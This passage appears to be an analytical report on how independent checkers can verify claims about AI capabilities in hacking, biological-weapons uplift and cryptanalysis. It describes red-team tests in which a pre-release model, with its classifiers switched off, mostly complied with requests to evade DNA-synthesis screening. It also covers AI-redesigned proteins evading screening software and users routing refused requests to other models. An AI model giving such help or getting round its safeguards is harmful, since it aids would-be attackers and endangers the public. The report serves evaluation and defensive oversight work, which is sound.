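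Those were a tiny fraction of the total. Maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest, publishing only cryptographic fingerprints for some. In the first week, then, outsiders could confirm that the model had found several remarkable flaws, but could not confirm the claim that it had found "thousands."

Anthropic based the larger number on a sample of 198 of the model's reports. Security contractors had reviewed these and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. According to *Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos raise questions*, the technology site Tom's Hardware objected that 198 cases were thin evidence for the claim and that many involved old software or flaws that were impractical to exploit. The way the reports were chosen and reviewed is a bigger weakness than the sample's size. Anthropic says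 it sends the most severe findings to human reviewers, so the reports they saw may not resemble the rest, and it was paying the reviewers. If it had drawn the 198 reports at random, the true rate of agreement would very likely lie between about 84% and 93%. An outside checker under a confidentiality agreement could have improved on this within days by drawing a random sample from the full list and reproducing each flaw in it.

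### Could older or smaller models have done the same?

Even if every flaw was real, Mythos Preview might have added little to what attackers could already do. The security startup AISLE reported that some small, freely downloadable models could recognize several of Anthropic's showcase flaws. This check is useful because anyone can run it without Anthropic's permission, but how much it proves depends on what the small models were given. Recognizing a flaw in a passage of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000. A fair comparison would give an older model the same code, instructions and budget as Mythos Preview.

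The maintainers of curl, a code library for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs in existence, and its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find.

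On the other side, Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners and other defenders up to $100 million in free use of the model. The extra searching might have made the count jump even if the model had been no better than its predecessor.

In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic ran three models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and got no further. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully up-to-date targets. The test mixes finding flaws with exploiting them, and Anthropic was testing its own models, but outsiders with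 access to the models could repeat it on the same public code.

The sceptics have a weaker case on exploits. CyberGym, the benchmark Newport cited, tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw from a description of it. It is a poor measure of whether a model can find new flaws or build a complete attack. Epoch AI also considers CyberGym scores close to their ceiling, which would hide some of the difference between the models. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who saw no difference between the two models were looking at scores from the early version of Mythos Preview.

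Anthropic's system card reports that almost every successful run in its version of the Firefox test used the same two flaws, and that the setup left out some of the browser's defenses. The high number of successes therefore doesn't mean there were many different break-ins. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models when those two flaws were removed.

Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. It published this assessment on June 11, more than two months after the announcement, and relied partly on benchmarks that did not exist in April. AISI was able to establish within a week of the announcement that the model could carry out a long attack on a weak network. It took much longer to work out which tasks the model did better than competing models, and by how much.

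### When outsiders have nothing to rerun

Some claims about AI and hacking are about events, and testing the model is of limited use for checking them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. Security researchers complained that the report contained very little they could check. When companies describe an intrusion, they normally publish technical traces, such as the network addresses the attackers used, so that other organizations can search their own records for the same intruder.

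AISI's later tests make such a campaign more plausible, because they show that a newer model can run a long attack on a weakly defended network with little help. But they can't show that anyone did so in 2025. Hugging Face's fast reconstruction of its own breach suggests that an investigator with Anthropic's account records and the victims' logs might settle that question in days. Outsiders without those records couldn't settle it, however credible Anthropic seemed.

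The other example is a 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management that attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected that the paper listed almost every major ransomware group as using AI without giving evidence, and MIT withdrew the paper.

A checker could have found what was wrong with that claim without a model, a cyber range or a secret log. They could have asked what counted as an AI attack, picked twenty of the incidents at random and looked for evidence of AI use in each. If a criminal used a chatbot only to polish a threatening email, the victim's computers would probably hold no trace of it, so people should have asked how anyone could arrive at a figure as precise as 80%.

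## How can a claim about biological weapons be checked, and which parts take months?

Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range, where a model can attempt a whole attack on a simulated target. Responsible testers won't have someone make a dangerous virus to find out whether a chatbot helps, so every test uses a safer substitute. The substitutes closest to real laboratory work take the longest.

| Method | Time | What it measures | What it leaves open |
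|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Hours to days | How well the model answers hard questions about biology | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Expert questioning | Days | What a specialist can get out of the model | What other people would get out of it |
| Agent tasks | Days | Whether the model can do multi-step computer work by itself | Whether anyone could do the physical work |
| Planning studies | Weeks | Whether people write better plans with the model than without it | Whether the plans would succeed |
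| Laboratory trials | Months | Whether people do better practical work with the model | Whether they could get materials, escape detection or do more with a newer model |

These times assume that the testers already have both the test and the right version of the model.

### What SecureBio found in four days

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that a prepared team can produce preliminary findings in a working week. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests AI models, got access to OpenAI's model on Monday, October 26, 2026, and delivered its preliminary findings that Friday. It received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model.

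One of the knowledge tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covers how to solve problems that come up in virology experiments, and some of its questions include images. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%.

That result was only about three points higher than the score of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved slightly on one of SecureBio's other knowledge tests and did worse on two. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a distinct jump in biological capability. These results would have been good grounds to doubt a claim made that autumn that the new model was far more dangerous than the last, but they would not have shown that either model was safe.

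SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which makes sense for a measure of knowledge but can distort comparisons. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 during a week of access in April 2026, two of the comparison models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some tests. Their scores came from the remaining questions, which may have been easier.

SecureBio switched off OpenAI's classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests) and asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help in evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. The first version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused every such request without the classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI responded with an updated version that refused them all.

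Versions with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so an ordinary customer would not have got this help. The model's failure to refuse would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted user. A perfect score after the correction is encouraging, but a developer can fix the behavior that one benchmark measures without making the model refuse similar requests. Testers who expect to report a fault could hold back some questions for the retest.

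### Expert questioning and agent tasks

SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a more open-ended test. Two leading experts in pandemic science gave a version of the model without safeguards short, general prompts, like those an adversary without specialized knowledge might use to look for ideas. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats.

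Experts can follow up a worrying answer in ways that a fixed test can't. But this assessment relied on the judgment of only two people. Outsiders cannot repeat it, because OpenAI withheld the specific findings on the grounds that publishing them could be dangerous. The experts were also not good substitutes for novices, because they would recognize a promising idea that a novice might overlook.

In agent tasks, the model has to do the work itself on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three kinds of task, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running code from an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly, so at least some of this skill carries over to the laboratory.

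Agents do much worse when they have to work out what the task should be. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories and asked agents to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge they weren't using. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable plan. Even so, an untrained person would need help with this sort of choice and might not know what hint to give.

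### Studies of people planning on paper

In an uplift study done on paper, participants can finish the planning quickly. Anthropic gave participants in its trials up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. Recruiting participants and having experts grade the plans can make the study take weeks.

Two early studies found that access to an AI model had little effect. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Gupta and colleagues report that the study found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), meaning that a gap at least that large would be common even if AI made no difference. With only 15 teams, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates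 and half students. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that GPT-4 improved participants' accuracy at most mildly, and that the improvement was not statistically significant. Both studies date from 2024, and RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

More recent computer-based work shows a much larger effect. Across the eight sets of tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The true advantage may have been larger on one of the hardest tasks, because the researchers gave participants the key published paper, which a novice working alone would have had to find.

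The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. Some used an early version of the Beam model, and others used Kimi K3, an existing model. This design can show what Beam adds to the AI help people can already get, but not what it adds to a web search. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

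### Trials in a real laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each had about three days to complete a common, harmless procedure with bacteria. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

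If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favor about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four of five with AI and three of five without it, though the paper's description of the second attempts implies two of five without it. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to hide any difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the pilot as evidence that researchers can measure practical uplift, and warn that such studies can take months to plan and run.

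*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, run by Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups, one with only the internet and one that could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

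The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on keeping cells alive in culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. Even that difference was not quite statistically significant.

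These figures don't prove that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, but far fewer people finished than expected. At the success rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from roughly a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

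Partial progress was more informative. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. They also pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it fits the step-by-step results, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

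Researchers disagree about whether such trials should aim for statistical significance. Romero-Severson and colleagues think people and procedures vary too much for that, and prefer detailed observations of how people use the AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. A small observational study may explain why a particular user got stuck, but a government could not safely be reassured by the lack of a clear effect in ten people.

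### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the Active Site trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as a co-author of the trial wrote for METR (2026). Yet it scored only 44% on the harder form of the VCT, so a model can be better than the experts and still be wrong more often than right on difficult questions. A novice may spend a week acting on one of these errors, many of which an expert may spot.

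Experts also write the questions in knowledge tests, so the questions use the right technical terms and include the relevant details. A beginner in a laboratory may not know what has gone wrong or how to describe it. In the trial, 40% of the participants with access to AI never uploaded an image to it. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so extra use alone did not seem to solve the problem.

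People also need practical skill, which they learn by watching and doing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. A model's test score can also rise without much effect on the final result if one stage stops almost everyone and the model helps only with the others.

What to expect from newer models depends on how much of the weak result was due to a lack of practical skill and how much to bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Better models can remove the obstacle of bad advice, but they may do less for someone who handles the equipment badly.

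The 2025 result therefore can't be assumed to hold for a model from late 2026. But only another trial could show whether more accurate advice would help more novices finish the work. It is hard to run such trials fast enough to keep up with new models. Hong and colleagues' paper is dated February 18, 2026, almost eight months after the first laboratory session. Six days later, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. The trial also covered only novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

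Vaccaro and colleagues propose a shortcut: use earlier trials to work out how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then estimate it for a new model from its scores alone. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the predicted uplift, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. Once the weights were estimated, a checker could forecast uplift within hours of getting the scores. For laboratory work, though, only one large public trial exists, which isn't enough to estimate how uplift changes between model generations. For now, a checker could use the method to decide which models most need a new trial, but shouldn't treat its output as a measurement.

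### How much uplift is "material"?

Any help counts as some uplift, so a checker needs a threshold for how much matters. The framework that Gupta and colleagues at Amazon published in July 2026 sets several requirements for concluding that uplift is material. For example, testers must set minimum and maximum levels of training for participants, and the scenarios must involve weapons capable of causing at least 100 casualties. Technical experts then grade each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, while a separate panel judges operational matters such as the risk of getting caught.

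The Amazon team used three groups. One planned without the model, one had the model from the start, and one planned without it on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. This design separates the model's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one, which may matter if the person of concern already has a plan.

Amazon required an improvement of at least 10% of the scale. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth worrying about. The two measures can give different results. If a model raised the estimated chance of a successful attack from 1% to 6%, the increase would be sixfold but only five percentage points, which is below Amazon's threshold. A rise from 50% to 65% would exceed Amazon's threshold, although the ratio is only 1.3.

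If the number of attempts stayed the same, the second change would cause more successful attacks. The first might still be more worrying, because it could make an attack seem feasible to many people who would otherwise never have tried. Both rules also depend heavily on averages. If a model helped one participant in fifty produce a workable plan and did nothing for the rest, the average would hardly change. A checker should report the best plans as well as the average improvement.

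No threshold translates directly into a number of attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future version of the Active Site trial to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an informed guess, and the same forecasters had expected many more participants to finish the 2025 trial than did.

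Some newer tests don't have a threshold yet. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra attempted several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work, but OpenAI said it did not yet know what result would indicate concerning uplift. In an emergency, such a test could show what the model did, but not whether it was too dangerous to release.

### Anthropic's five cases

All these methods test what people could do with a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes what some users did, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to AI models. In another, a reseller's customer had Claude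 Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on a different group of viruses, which took about an hour. The last two cases involved research on toxins, mostly with stated medical aims.

The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* was stronger than Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote that it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm, and that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude. Its classifiers had also let much of the work through. They did not stop the Opus 5 application and hardly interfered with the toxin research. Anthropic later banned the accounts it had found.

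The evidence for all this is in private user logs. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. Outsiders therefore can't contact the researchers or compare the account with their published work. They could test whether Opus 5 can draft a full grant application on a harmless topic in an hour, but success would show only that the story is plausible.

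Other AI companies may be the best source of independent evidence. Anthropic says that the platform in the first case used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and that Anthropic shared its findings with the affected companies and with governments. A competitor could search its own records for the same users and requests, and a match would be much stronger evidence than Anthropic's statement alone.

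An outside team with confidential access to Anthropic's logs could confirm the dates, the models involved and what the classifiers blocked. It could also ask virologists to rate the conversations without telling them which ones had worried Anthropic. These ratings would be especially useful because Anthropic chose the five cases for being notable. A separate 30-day search of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The team could review all of them to see how unusual the published cases were.

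Even complete logs might not show what a scientist intended or did in the laboratory. In the first case, Anthropic inferred from research documents that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal, but a conversation with a chatbot isn't proof that an experiment took place. The logs are also incomplete because the platform sent some requests through a service that did not keep their content.

Uplift would be even harder to establish. In one case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu, but the classifiers restricted that work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimated that Claude had provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. An outside biologist could read the conversations and assess that estimate. But nobody can observe how far the researcher would have got without Claude, and the logs contain no comparison group.

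## How can a claim be checked when its evidence is too dangerous to publish?

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't say which cryptography was affected or what the weaknesses were. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that have no publicly known fast solution. Mathematicians normally check a claim by publishing it and letting others look for mistakes, but publishing these weaknesses might have given spies and thieves a method of attack.

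### A week of warnings

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately warning US officials since the summer, months before the public heard. The companies said they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei does not name his sources.

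RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect much of today's web traffic and card payments. Governments want to replace them with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

| Date | What the public learned | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards | The mathematics, and outside cryptographers' assessment of it |
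| December 2 | US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use | Only how the official advice had changed |
| December 3 | A British official said the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work | Nothing about the discovery itself |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI said the discoveries were theirs | Nothing about the discovery itself |

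The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect the US government's own, called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat." The same day, it and two other agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal" and that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

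Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. In *The world is not ending* (2026), a US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that people did not have to hoard food. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Bitcoin rose by about $1,400 within three minutes but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. It was then more than 25% below Tuesday's close. The companies had not said whether the weaknesses affected elliptic curves, which Bitcoin's signatures use, so traders had little information to act on.

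### Reading between the lines

The two American notices may both have been accurate. Within hours of the notices, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda suggested in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the attack might work but cost more than most organizations can afford. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin pointed out in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them decades later, which is a serious risk for an intelligence agency but hardly matters to someone buying books online.

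Experts also tried to work out which algorithms were affected. The NSA had told operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including the common 256-bit elliptic curves, while still accepting larger curves and RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident. The agency's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curves and RSA, so he would have expected the same list with or without a new attack. Bellovin took the NSA's acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem RSA relies on, but Prince had told people to worry about RSA too.

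Prince had been briefed but couldn't share what he knew. The others were interpreting the same few sentences, and no outsider could tell which of them was right.

The official endorsements are some evidence that the discovery is real. The NSA has the expertise to judge the discovery and did not make it. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "new" and "valid." But his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), so his endorsement may not reflect a second check. Anthropic and OpenAI also did not say whether they had separately found the same weaknesses. If they had, each discovery would be much stronger evidence for the other.

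### Why some findings are easier to check

By July 2026, Anthropic had published two results from Claude Mythos, and outsiders could check one much more easily than the other.

The first was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. It roughly halved the system's security, measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so a fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide that work by about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers had published a weakened version as a challenge, and Anthropic's program recovered its secret key in a few hours. Anyone could run the program and see whether it worked.

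The second result was a modest improvement on a 2013 attack against a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. The weakened form scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the full 10, 12 or 14. An attacker would first need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the victim's key. The attack would then take 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, or about 20 million years on a machine that did a trillion a second. Nobody can run the attack to time it, so experts have to read the analysis and decide whether Anthropic counted the operations correctly and whether some overlooked requirement cancels the improvement.

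If the evidence has to stay secret, a claimant could still demonstrate an attack like the one on HAWK. A small theoretical speed-up is harder to check, because the analysis is the only evidence and someone has to read it.

A machine-checked proof can help with part of this problem. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and rules. It can settle whether a theorem is true, even when the proof is too long for anyone to read carefully. People still have to confirm that the theorem describes the real system and that the result matters in practice.

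Anthropic's lattice work shows that a correct theorem about an attack does not necessarily imply a practical danger. Anthropic shared the work on November 16 with several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out 14 days later. The group found that, against the current standards, the new attack would need vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which were already far from practical. The attack's advantage appears as *n*, one measure of the lattice, grows, but the standards fix *n* at 256 and add components for extra security. Even a flawless proof about growing *n* would therefore not show that anyone could break the standards today. The group did expect researchers to improve the attack soon, so it recommended using the highest security level each application can support.

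A complete proof usually reveals the method, so a claimant with a dangerous result couldn't publish the proof. A trusted examiner could run the checker in private and publish only the theorem, though even the theorem might help a competent adversary work out where to look.

### Solving a fresh challenge

People can also show that they know how to do something without explaining how. An examiner sets a new problem that the claimant could solve only with the claimed ability, and anyone can check the answer.

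Suppose somebody claims to have a fast way to factor numbers. The examiner secretly picks two primes, 83 and 97, and announces only their product, 8,051. The claimant replies "83 and 97." Anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers, without learning how the claimant found them. The claimant could have factored a number this small by trying every possibility, so a real test needs a problem that known methods can't solve in the time allowed.

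For elliptic curves, the best published general method for ordinary computers takes about 2^(b/2) steps to recover a b-bit key. An AI company might have enough chips to do a quadrillion steps a second. At that speed, a 120-bit key would take about 19 minutes, so recovering one wouldn't be evidence of a better method. A 160-bit key would take about 38 years. If the company recovered ten fresh 160-bit keys in a week, it would almost certainly have something better than the published method.

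The examiner should generate the curves and keys on an isolated machine, because a company that stole the keys would also pass the test. To check a claim about a model, the examiner should also watch the model do the work, because human cryptographers might have found the attack and used the model to write it up.

This kind of test has other limits. It doesn't show which other systems the same method might break. A pass at 160 bits doesn't establish how much computing power an attack at 256 bits would need, although results at several sizes would show how quickly the requirement grows. If the claimant fails, the method may still work but need more computing power than the company could spare. A speed-up like Anthropic's for AES would be too small to test this way.

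Cryptography is unusually well suited to challenges that test a claimed capability, because the answers are harmless strings of numbers. A biological challenge would have to use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, as other tests of a model's biological capabilities do.

### Committing to a finding with a hash

A claimant can also commit to the content of a secret finding now and let people check it later. A cryptographic hash function makes this possible by turning any text into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. With the widely used SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

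A company could write down which algorithm is weak and how the attack works, publish the fingerprint of that document, and release the document a year later. Anyone could then recompute the fingerprint, and a match would show that the company hadn't altered the document in the meantime.

The document should include a long random number so that outsiders can't guess its contents from the fingerprint. Without that number, if the company committed to one short sentence naming the weak algorithm, an outsider could put each of the few dozen plausible names into the sentence, compute the fingerprints and see which one matched.

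A matching hash proves only that the text existed when the company published the hash. The text could still be wrong, and a person could have written it instead of a model. A dishonest claimant could also publish hashes of ten different guesses and later reveal only the correct one, unless an examiner had recorded all ten hashes and required the claimant to reveal the text behind each. But nobody can force a claimant to reveal a text that turns out to be embarrassing.

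A hash is therefore of little use to a minister who has to decide this week, but it makes the claimant easier to hold to account later. Anthropic had published hashes for some of the software flaws it attributed to Mythos Preview in April. The joint statement of December 5 contained none. If the companies had included one, the public could eventually have compared their private findings with the statement.

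### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists faced the same problem well before AI companies did. By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the teams' papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them.

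In December 2011, the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let people repeat the work. After reviewing revised versions at the end of March 2012, it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further clarification. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

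In those months, the authors had clarified their results, and Fouchier had explained that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Board members had heard a confidential briefing, and the government had just issued a new policy on overseeing research that could be misused. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting had favored full publication after a delay, partly because countries watching for dangerous flu strains could use the information.

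The government had also failed to find a workable way to give the withheld details only to the people who needed them. The board's first advice had depended on such a system.

The second answer is not necessarily the correct one. A third of the members who voted on Fouchier's paper still opposed publishing it, and Michael Osterholm, a board member, thought the organizers had tilted the second meeting toward publication. But the episode shows that a capable panel can change its conclusion within about three months as it gets better information, so a panel asked for an answer in days should say what might change its mind.

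The reversal was also possible only because the papers were withheld first. If the journals had published them in December and the board had later decided that was a mistake, nobody could have recalled them.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

A team led by Microsoft researchers handled a similar problem differently in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences that resemble known threats. The researchers suspected that AI tools could redesign a harmful protein in a way that evaded the software but might still leave the protein working. They generated tens of thousands of redesigned versions on a computer and ran them through several screening programs, which missed many of them.

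The researchers kept the finding private and took it to the people who make and use the screening software, who could test it on their own systems. Several programs were fixed before publication. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study didn't show how many would have been dangerous.

The published paper described the problem and the general approach but left out the riskiest data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, manages access to that material in tiers based on how hazardous it is. Researchers who want access must say who they are and what they plan to do with the material. The NSABB's first advice had needed roughly this kind of system, but the US government couldn't set one up in time.

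Tiered access lets critics examine the evidence after publication, but it isn't fast and it depends on the gatekeeper's judgment. A critic without a recognized institution may have trouble getting access, even if they are the one who would find a mistake. The approach also worked well here because the team knew which companies had to make the fixes. Millions of organizations use cryptography, so Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't have briefed everyone who needed to act without the secret getting out.

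### Should a small panel decide?

There is a fairly strong case for having a small panel with security clearances check a claim whose details would help attackers. Its members can read the full method, ask for a demonstration and question the people who made the discovery before a leak forces a hurried announcement. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis, and he considers its quiet involvement sensible.

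Outsiders can't correct a mistake they can't see. Valsorda was already planning to move the systems he is responsible for off 256-bit elliptic curves. If he had misread the NSA, some of that effort would have been misdirected, and everyone who could have told him so was barred from speaking. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If officials judged one of those models too harshly or too leniently, no independent expert could notice.

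The lattice review was a useful compromise. A few experts saw the work in confidence for two weeks, and then everyone could read both the papers and the experts' assessment. The members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group serve in a personal capacity, and anyone who thinks they underestimated the attack can try to show it. The group is new and informal. Kanchwala (2026) noted in *'Not An Anthropic Group'* that when it launched in late November, it had not explained how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The lattice attack was safe to publish because it was so far from practical, so the group's success there is only weak evidence that it could handle a working attack on systems in use.

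When a finding has to stay secret, two small panels working separately would be better than one, because each might catch errors the other missed. At least one should include people from outside government and the company. Both panels should publish who reviewed the evidence, whether they saw the attack run or only read about it, and whether anyone dissented. They should also set a date to reconsider whether the details can be released.

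A panel could have set the companies a private challenge in December and announced only whether they had passed, without naming the weak algorithm. The agencies had already revealed on December 2 that a weakness existed. Adversaries would have learned a little about how far the attack had progressed, but people outside government would have had better evidence than official assurances.

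## How much accuracy do rapid reviews lose?

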